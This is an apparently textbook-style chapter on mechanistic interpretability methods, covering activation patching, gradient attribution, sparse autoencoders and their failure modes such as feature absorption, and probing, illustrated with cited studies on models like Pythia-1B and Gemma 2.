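The most direct way to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour is to change each candidate part in turn and see whether the output changes. This works best when the behaviour has a clear right answer and the inputs come in matched pairs, so researchers have often tried it on subject–verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Pythia-1B that make it write "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B is a small open model with 16 layers, 128 attention heads and 131,072 MLP neurons.

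### The steps of a search

1. Choose a task and write contrast pairs. Yao and colleagues generated 400 pairs from templates, with only the number of the subject changing within a pair. The second noun, "cabinet", stops the model from getting every verb right by matching the nearest noun.
2. Check that the model can do the task. Pythia-1B preferred the correct verb in both sentences of 94.8% of the pairs.
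3. Choose an output measure. They used the logarithm of p(is)/p(are), which they call the agreement gap, G. It averaged 3.48 on the first sentence of a pair, making the right verb roughly 32 times as probable as the wrong one, and −3.48 on the second.
4. Intervene on each unit in turn. They replaced a unit's value with its average over many sentences, then, in a separate run, with its value on the other sentence of the pair.
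5. Rank the units by effect and keep the strongest.
6. Test the chosen units on held-out inputs. They kept back 192 pairs for this.

The two interventions in step 4 give two scores, both of them indirect effects rescaled to a percentage:

necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G on the other sentence)

Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. Averaging its output cut the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Swapping its output changed the gap to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68%, so changing this head alone was usually enough to make the model prefer the wrong verb. A head in layer 15 had a weaker effect, and the others had almost none.

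Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons with a faster method, then checked the top candidates by intervention. They ended with 18 neurons, ten active at the subject and eight at the position just before the verb. Together with the head, these scored 78% for necessity and 83% for sufficiency. The search involved some judgement, since they added a few candidates by hand and dropped three that made no difference. They do not claim the set is the smallest or best possible.

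The same units also worked on sentences unlike those in the search, scoring 73% and 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. Necessity fell to 67% on short sentences with no second noun, and the units failed on templates with an adverb added at the end.

The location holds only for one set of weights. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 contributed most to this behaviour early in training, and the layer 13 head took over later while accuracy hardly changed. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410M. In every run, the set of top three heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

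### The cost of trying every unit

An exhaustive search runs the model at least once for each combination of unit and contrast pair. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. Suppose a researcher has a computer that completes 100 runs a second and 300 contrast pairs, the number that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses for each type of agreement sentence.

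| Unit | Number in the model | Runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 9,600 | Under 2 minutes |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 307,200 | 51 minutes |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | 138 million | 16 days |
| Pair of MLP neurons | About 10¹¹ | About 3 × 10¹³ | 10,000 years |

These figures count each neuron once, not once per position in the text. To find where in the text a neuron matters, a researcher must test it at each position separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

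### Estimating the effects from gradients

Gradient attribution avoids most of these runs by estimating each indirect effect without making the change. In the notation used earlier, where v is a unit's natural value and v′ the substitute, the estimate is:

IE ≈ (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

The last term is the slope of the output measure m with respect to the unit's value, at v. For a head or a layer, v is a vector and the multiplication is a dot product. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, finds the slopes for all units in one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for each contrast pair, however many units there are. For the 300 pairs above, that is 600 forward and 300 backward passes, instead of 138 million forward passes for the neurons alone.

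The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between v and v′. In the earlier example, patching a neuron lowered m from 0.70 to 0.25, a true effect of 0.45. If the neuron's value is 3 on "The key" and 0 on "The keys", and the slope at 3 is 0.05, the estimate is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. This is too low because the gradient measures the slope only at 3, and m changes faster at lower values.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the method misses important units. First, attention heads often give almost all their weight to one word, so their weights barely respond to a small change and the linear estimate can miss the effect of a larger one. They correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for what follows. Second, a unit's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers may nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating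 either can make the total look close to zero. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that the curvature at the unit itself hardly predicts it. The leading error has size ½|δᵀHδ|, where δ is the change in the unit's value and H holds the second derivatives of m. Dividing this by the size of the linear estimate gives a warning score. On one small model, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the units it flagged had badly wrong estimates.

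They also measured the average error on the five units with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 20% on identifying which of two people received something and 53% on recalling facts. Adding the second-order term in five small steps reduced the error to 4% on the first task but only to 49% on the second.

Errors of this size do not always spoil the ranking. In GPT-2, on the task about the two people, the plain linear method found 19 of the 20 most important heads. It ranked the other head 27th, although direct patching put it 7th, so a researcher who patched only the method's top 20 would have missed it. Syed and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a much weaker match for connections between units. Their estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects.

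Kramár and colleagues therefore use gradient attribution as a first filter. They then patch the highest-ranked units one by one to find any whose effects it overestimated. Underestimated units are harder to find, so the researchers also patch random groups of the remaining units and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

A newer variant, RelP, freezes the network's nonlinear operations at their current values before computing the gradient. Yao and colleagues used it to rank their neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares it with integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between v′ and v. RelP found smaller sets of neurons than integrated gradients did, using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's agreement behaviour.

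### Search costs by unit and method

Mueller and colleagues list how the number of passes grows for each combination of unit and method. In the table, l is the number of layers, d the number of neurons in an activation vector, f the number of features in an autoencoder's dictionary, and K the number of groups a researcher chooses for a clustering method. "Constant" means the number of passes does not grow with the size of the model.

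| Method | Layers and blocks | Neurons | Sets of neurons | Directions and subspaces off the neuron axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | l | l × d | 2 to the power l × d | Impossible |
| Gradient attribution | Constant | Constant | Not advised | Not applicable |
| Probing | l | Not applicable | l | l |
| Alignment search | l | l × d, or l with newer methods | l | l |
| Sparse autoencoders | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | l × f, or constant with gradients |
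| Clustering | K | K | K | K |

Attention heads have no column of their own, but a researcher can search them the same way as neurons, and there are far fewer of them. A researcher could score a set of neurons by adding up its members' gradient scores, but Mueller and colleagues advise against this because neurons interact and duplicate one another's effects.

Exhaustive search is impossible for directions because there are infinitely many of them. Even if each coordinate of a direction could take only ten values, Pythia-1B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream would give about 10²⁰⁴⁸ candidates. Researchers instead find directions by training something such as a probe, an autoencoder or an alignment search (which learns a rotation that isolates a chosen concept). The table leaves out this training time, which for an autoencoder can exceed a day on one high-end processor, even when the model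 being studied has fewer than a billion parameters.

### What each unit can show

Patching a whole layer at every position is uninformative because all the information passes through it, but patching it at one position is more useful. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did this for subject-verb agreement. Changing the subject noun's activations in early layers strongly changed the verb, and by the middle layers, information about the subject had reached later words. Such a test shows roughly at which layer the grammatical number leaves the noun, but not which components detect or move it. Mueller and colleagues recommend using layers mainly to narrow a search or to edit the model, though the best place to edit may differ from the place a search finds.

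A head is the natural unit for studying how information moves from one word to another. The layer 13 head in Pythia-1B carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. But a head's output is a vector, with 256 dimensions in this model, and can carry other information at the same time. Yao and colleagues trained a search for the part of this vector that affects agreement and found that a single direction had about the same effect as the whole head. Changing the other 255 dimensions hardly affected agreement. The name "agreement head" therefore describes only a small part of the head's output, and Mueller and colleagues consider almost all heads polysemantic.

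Studying individual neurons can give a more exact account. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced most of one MLP block's effect on agreement to a single neuron, number 2069. A positive value promotes plural verbs and suppresses singular ones, and a negative value does the reverse. In Pythia-1B, the ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that are not nouns. The model seems to treat singular as the default there, which patching a layer could not have shown. Some of the eight later neurons push towards the correct verb, and others push against it.

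The number of neurons a search finds depends on which neurons it counts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that sets of neurons drawn from inside MLP blocks, after the nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the blocks' outputs. The earlier *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that intervening on 5–20% of neurons had the largest effect on simple agreement. Larger sets had a smaller effect because many of the remaining neurons weakly favoured the wrong verb. Even a small set is hard to interpret if its neurons are polysemantic.

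### Compensation and redundancy

A search that changes one unit at a time can miss causes. Several teams have found that when they ablate one attention head, other heads that had contributed little start performing its function. Researchers call these backup heads, and they call the wider pattern of compensation the Hydra effect.

Suppose head A adds 2 to the agreement gap, while head B adds nothing when A is active but 1.5 when A is ablated. Ablating A alone lowers the gap by only 0.5, ablating B alone leaves it unchanged, and ablating both lowers it by 2. The search would therefore rank A as minor and B as irrelevant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that philosophers call this problem preemption, where one cause stops another from acting. A researcher can detect it by repeating the search with A ablated.

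Simultaneous redundancy is harder to detect. If two neurons each have the value 1 and feed a third unit whose output is their sum, capped at 1, then removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. One-at-a-time ablation gives each neuron an effect of zero, and so does gradient attribution, because the slope is zero when the sum is above the cap. These results give a researcher no reason to test the two neurons together, and there are too many pairs to test them all, as the table of costs shows.

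Running the contrast in the other direction reveals both neurons. If the researcher starts from a sentence on which both are 0 and sets either one to 1, the third unit's output rises from 0 to 1. Mueller recommends using both directions and more varied inputs, some of which may activate only one of two neurons that usually act together. Researchers can also build sets greedily, one unit at a time, but this may not find the best set.

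It is unclear how often the second problem occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and expected that several causes of one effect would usually add up, so each would have a measurable effect. But if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, searches that test one component at a time will consistently under-report those kinds.

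### The case of the hallucination neurons

Some researchers pick out neurons with a sparse probe instead of intervening on each one. The probe reads all the neurons at once, but a penalty during training forces most of its weights to zero, and the researchers report the neurons whose weights are not zero. *H-Neurons* (Gao et al., 2025) used this method to find neurons that predict hallucination, in which the model states something false as fact. These neurons made up less than 0.1% of the MLP neurons in the models studied, and the paper argues that they drive a broader tendency to comply too readily with users.

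Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested such neurons in five models on six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons. They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. The probe selected nine neurons for general trivia, eight for biomedical questions and four for questions people had typed into a search engine, with AUROC scores of 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628. They then applied five checks. (For the trivia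 questions, all but the fourth check used a repeat of the search, which selected ten neurons.)

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the chosen neurons have close substitutes? | Over 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | 19 of 22 |
| Does the probe choose the same neurons from resampled data? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does a probe that spreads its weight over similar neurons rank the same ones highest? | Under 50% in common | 0% to 25% |
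| Does suppressing them do more than suppressing random neurons in the same layers? | Similar effects | Trivia accuracy of 47.2% against 48.2%, and 49.6% with no change |
| Do other datasets give the same neurons? | Overlap at or near zero | 0 to 0.29, with no neuron common to all three |

Overlap is the number of neurons two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. The first three results have the same explanation. If two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the probe needs only one of them, and the penalty makes it drop the other. Which one it keeps depends on small chance variations in the data, and the model may rely more on the one the probe dropped.

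The fourth check is weaker evidence of a causal role than Cavus and colleagues take it to be. They rely on the statistically significant change in accuracy when the chosen neurons were suppressed, but their test compared suppression with no change, not with suppressing random neurons, which produced a drop more than half as large. Doubling the chosen neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If these neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. In a medical version of the model, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 percentage points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8.

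The probes detect a real signal. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, when chance would almost never produce even one, and the trivia probe scored 0.868 on biomedical questions it had not trained on. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in the medical version's set, though Cavus and colleagues did not test it alone. They conclude that the signal is spread over a larger group of correlated neurons, from which the probe selects a few representatives. Those few can help warn of likely errors, after being checked on the relevant subject, but someone looking for the source of hallucination has no good reason to prefer them to the neurons the probe left out.

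## Discovering concepts that no one specified in advance

For the searches described so far, someone chooses a behaviour and usually writes contrast pairs. A researcher who wants to know which concepts a model represents has no such behaviour or pairs to start from, and cannot test every direction in activation space because there are infinitely many. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a finite list of features, often tens of thousands, which researchers can rank, inspect and test one at a time. But the method makes assumptions about what concepts are like, and these affect which features it finds.

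### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 8, for every token. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a list of feature activations, f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ, often ReLU, removes negative values, and after training most activations are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to reduce a loss:

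L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when x̂ is close to x. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In the original version, S(f) is the sum of the activations. The researcher also chooses the number of features, called the dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest activations on each token, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

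In the two-neuron space used earlier, concept A lies along (0.6, 0.8), B along (0.8, −0.6) and C along (1, 0). When only C is present, the activation is (1, 0). A dictionary containing all three directions can rebuild this as 1 × C or as 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B. The activations add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty correctly favours C alone. Projection alone could not distinguish the two. However, the penalty would favour C just as strongly if the text had contained A and B, with C only a name for their combination.

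The method assumes that each concept is a single direction, that the contributions of different concepts add up, and that few concepts are present at once. It can work very well when these assumptions hold. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) made artificial activations from four concepts that occurred independently, and their autoencoder recovered all four directions.

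A trained dictionary has too many features to read through, so researchers rank them by relevance to the task. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compare each feature's average activation on texts with and without a property. In a study of spelling, Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse probe to recognise a word's first letter and kept the features with the largest weights. They also set features to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Activation differences and probe weights show only association, while zeroing a feature measures its indirect effect on the model's output. Gradients can estimate this effect for the whole dictionary at once. Researchers then label the top features by reading the texts that activate them most, or have a language model write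 the labels, though either kind of label can be wrong.

### Different dictionary sizes give different units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. They tested this hope on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations better with about the same number of active features:

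| Features in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

To find where the improvement came from, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the error falls, the added feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, they classed a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

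By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary were new compared with the smaller one. One of these new features was active on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

The remaining features overlapped with ones in the smaller dictionary. Some were narrower versions of a single feature, but others resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to rebuild a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and rebuild the same square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they add no information.

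They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

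The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they do not fully account for the Einstein feature. Somebody also chose the second autoencoder's size and sparsity constraint, so there is no more reason to treat its entries as atomic than those of the first. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that ever larger dictionaries will converge on a single true list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. A claim that a model has a feature for some concept is incomplete without the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

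### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case l and another for those starting with a capital L. This split does little harm, because both features are easy to find and their labels are accurate. To detect splits, they train a probe on the best feature for a letter and then add the next best. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same method and counts a split when the extra feature raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the right tokens and flags few wrong ones.

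Absorption is harder to notice. Feature 6510 in a Gemma dictionary seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Feature 1085 was active on "short" and its variants instead.

The sparsity penalty explains the gap. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and t, at right angles and each of length 1, so the activation on the word "short" is s + t. Rebuilding it from a separate feature for each concept incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along s + t can rebuild it with an activation of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Combining the concepts loses nothing, because "short" always starts with S. Training therefore adds the general concept to the specific feature and switches the general feature off for that word. Chanin and colleagues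 reproduced this in their artificial data with one change, making one concept occur only when another did.

They also checked that feature 1085 carried the spelling information. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's did, but the feature was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually was. Zeroing feature 1085 affected the model's spelling far more than zeroing any other feature. This effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction before zeroing it.

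Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it. Dictionaries with few active features tended to have letter features that were precise but missed many words, while those with many active features tended to catch more words but with less precision. None matched an ordinary linear probe. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to detect, say, deception, because the feature could work on every example the researcher looks at and still stay inactive on a kind of deception that has its own feature.

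### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

No dictionary reconstructs an activation x exactly, so a study of features misses whatever is in the remainder, x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map from x could predict about half of this remainder, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. They conclude that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The size of the remainder was even easier to predict, and larger dictionaries mostly left large remainders on the same tokens as smaller ones.

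The other part of the remainder, which no linear map predicts, may be permanent. In middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well and had features that were harder to interpret, which suggests that this part contains few ordinary features left to find. It still affects the model's predictions, since both parts contributed to the loss of predictive accuracy roughly in proportion to their size.

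Researchers often avoid that loss by adding the remainder back when they intervene on a feature, as Chanin and colleagues did. The model then behaves normally apart from the intervention, but part of its computation remains unexplained. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were active much more often than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

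Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three kinds that training could only partly adjust. In the first kind, the feature directions were fixed at random values. In the second, each direction could move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder weights were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

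They measured explained variance and three other properties. For probing, they picked the one feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, and measured how accurately that feature classified new texts. For editing, they swapped feature values to make a model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan, while still saying that people there speak French. They also tested whether GPT-4o-mini could use a written description of a feature to predict when it would be active. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

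| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the description test, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the dictionary whose directions were kept near random values scored 0.88. A dictionary can therefore have readable features, decent probing accuracy and successful edits without capturing the model's own concepts. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any given concept by chance.

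The results still show some benefit from training. Across two models and several layers, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues say that the partly random dictionaries "match" the trained ones, but they compare each trained score with the best of the three partly random kinds, and no single kind came close on every measure. The strongest baseline is also not very random, because a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6 without breaking the 0.8 rule. This freedom does not fully explain the baseline's performance, since a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of up to about 0.3, only lowered the editing score to 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate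 autoencoders, and recommend testing every new design against the same three baselines.

### Whether single features matter to the output

A more direct test is to remove a feature and see how the model changes. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for features that respond to a single word and its variants. Such features are rare, but it is obvious what they should do. Wherever one was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in its word's logit, the score the model gives that word before converting scores into probabilities. As a control, they removed other features with similar activation strengths.

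Cho and colleagues chose features whose directions matched one word's embedding clearly better than any other word's. Removing these single-word features lowered the word's logit by significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across five models and seven sets of dictionaries. The way the features were chosen might alone produce this difference, so a further test used controls with similar alignment. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

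"Necessary" is a strong word for these effects. With GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the word's logit fell by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If nothing else changed, a fall of 0.26 would reduce the odds of the word by about 23%. Features in early layers had small direct effects but disrupted later layers more.

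The result also varied with the dictionaries. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues read off the model's ranking of words at the same layer. With LlamaScope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama models, the feature's word stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of features, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62–71%. This comparison mixes differences between dictionaries with differences between models. A comparison of two sets of dictionaries on the same Gemma models provides better evidence. Removing features for the same 627 words affected later layers more with one set than with the other. Researchers who show that a feature matters in one dictionary should repeat the test before assuming that its counterpart in another matters too.

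### Concepts that need more than one direction

A feature has only one direction, so no single feature can describe the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a feature whose direction points at Monday has the same value for Tuesday as for Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes the sparse autoencoder-based test that found this circle, and a similar one for months, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

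Even when activations form a circle on a plot, some points on the circle may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation at a weekday's name around the circle in equal steps. In an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. In a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, which may be why earlier researchers took the circle to be continuous.

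Gupta and colleagues also looked for texts that would place the activation between two days on the circle. Adding a time of day moved it around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that left open which of two days was meant moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, but it stayed in line with one of the days. The logits of the weekday names account for part of the step-like pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or temperatures may behave differently.

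Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how dictionaries represent such curved sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features, about as many as the set has dimensions, rebuilds every point.
- In shattering, different features cover different stretches of the set and are seldom active together.
- In dilution, many overlapping features share the work, and no small group is enough.

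They trained five types of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction even when there were many more features than dimensions in each set. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, different features responded most strongly to different days. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the days are separate states, one feature per day is a reasonable description. For temperature, dividing the values among separate features in a similar way would hide their order.

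Researchers can try to put the pieces back together. Features that cover one set may point in quite different directions, so cosine similarity is a poor guide. Bhalla and colleagues instead record whether each feature i is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fit a model from physics, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Grouping features with large positive or negative J recovered sets for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a set that nobody had looked for, which concerns imprecise measurements in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several sets make the groups less distinct.

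Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a mathematical reason for the fragments. Suppose a concept of strength t varies freely in d dimensions, and the autoencoder may use at most k features for it at a time, where k is less than d. To keep the error below ε, the number of features it needs is at least:

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

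C does not depend on the error. For a 16-dimensional concept with four features active at a time, the exponent is 3, so halving the error multiplies this minimum by eight. Once k reaches d, a fixed set of d directions is enough, but adding more can still lower the usual sparsity penalty. In the two-neuron example, A and B can rebuild any point in the plane, yet adding a third direction, C, reduces the penalty at (1, 0) from 1.4 to 1.

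Dalili and Mahdavi checked this on artificial data with TopK autoencoders, counting the features responsible for 90% of a concept's reconstruction. A 16-dimensional concept took about 32 features when 64 were active at a time, but about 647 when 32 were active, and reconstruction was worse. A four-dimensional concept took about eight at either setting. The minimum is probably two features per dimension, since activations cannot be negative and each axis needs one feature for each side of zero. If so, the 16-dimensional concept was intact with 64 active features and broke up only when the sparsity limit became too tight. Someone reading the dictionary trained with 32 active features would have had no obvious reason to suspect that the 647 features belonged to one concept.

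Their alternative gives each unit a small subspace. In GPT-2, they used 4,096 groups of six directions and kept the 20 most active groups for each token, so sparsity applied to groups rather than individual directions. The table compares this with the best result from three standard designs with the same total number of directions.

| Measure | Best standard design | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter cases in which other features fully absorbed the letter | 21.4% | 8.7% |
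| Average absorption for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predictive performance kept when rebuilt activations replace the originals | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score for predicting activity from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The comparison on families is biased towards the groups, because it credits a whole group of six directions but only single features in the standard designs. The first-letter test scores individual directions in every design, and the test of family members allows each design six, so these two tests are better evidence. The improvement comes with worse reconstruction and units that are harder to describe briefly. Researchers must also choose the group size before they know how many dimensions the concepts have.

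### Features as case distinctions

A feature can be useful even if the network does not compute with it, although much of this criticism assumes that the network should. Suppose a network represents colour and shape as two separate variables, and the autoencoder returns nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. The network does not use these nine features as variables, but they sort its inputs into nine groups. Software testers similarly divide a program's possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few from each. If a researcher confirms that the network treats the inputs within each group alike, such as all blue squares, they can answer a question about every possible image by answering it for each of the nine groups. Some knowledge may not break down into anything more basic. A footballer's birthplace, for example, does not follow from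 a general rule, so a model has to store such facts one by one, and a feature for each player may be the right level of detail.

A list of cases does little to predict how a network will handle inputs outside the list. A network that handles colour and shape separately might deal correctly with its first yellow square, but a researcher who knew only the nine features would have no reason to expect this. Absorption can also leave a feature inactive on inputs that plainly fit it, as when the "starts with S" feature was inactive on "short". Before relying on a feature as a case, a researcher therefore needs to test inputs on which it is inactive as well as those on which it is active.

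## Testing whether a model uses a concept you have in mind

Researchers often already know which concept to look for, such as harm in the case of the refused birthday cards. They usually start with a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations to detect the concept. A stricter test, distributed alignment search, swaps the supposed representation of the concept between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

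### What a probe shows

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is an activation vector, W is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers run the model on labelled inputs, record x at one layer, train W without changing the model, and measure accuracy on inputs they held back. A non-linear probe replaces W with a small network, often softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), so it can detect more complicated patterns.

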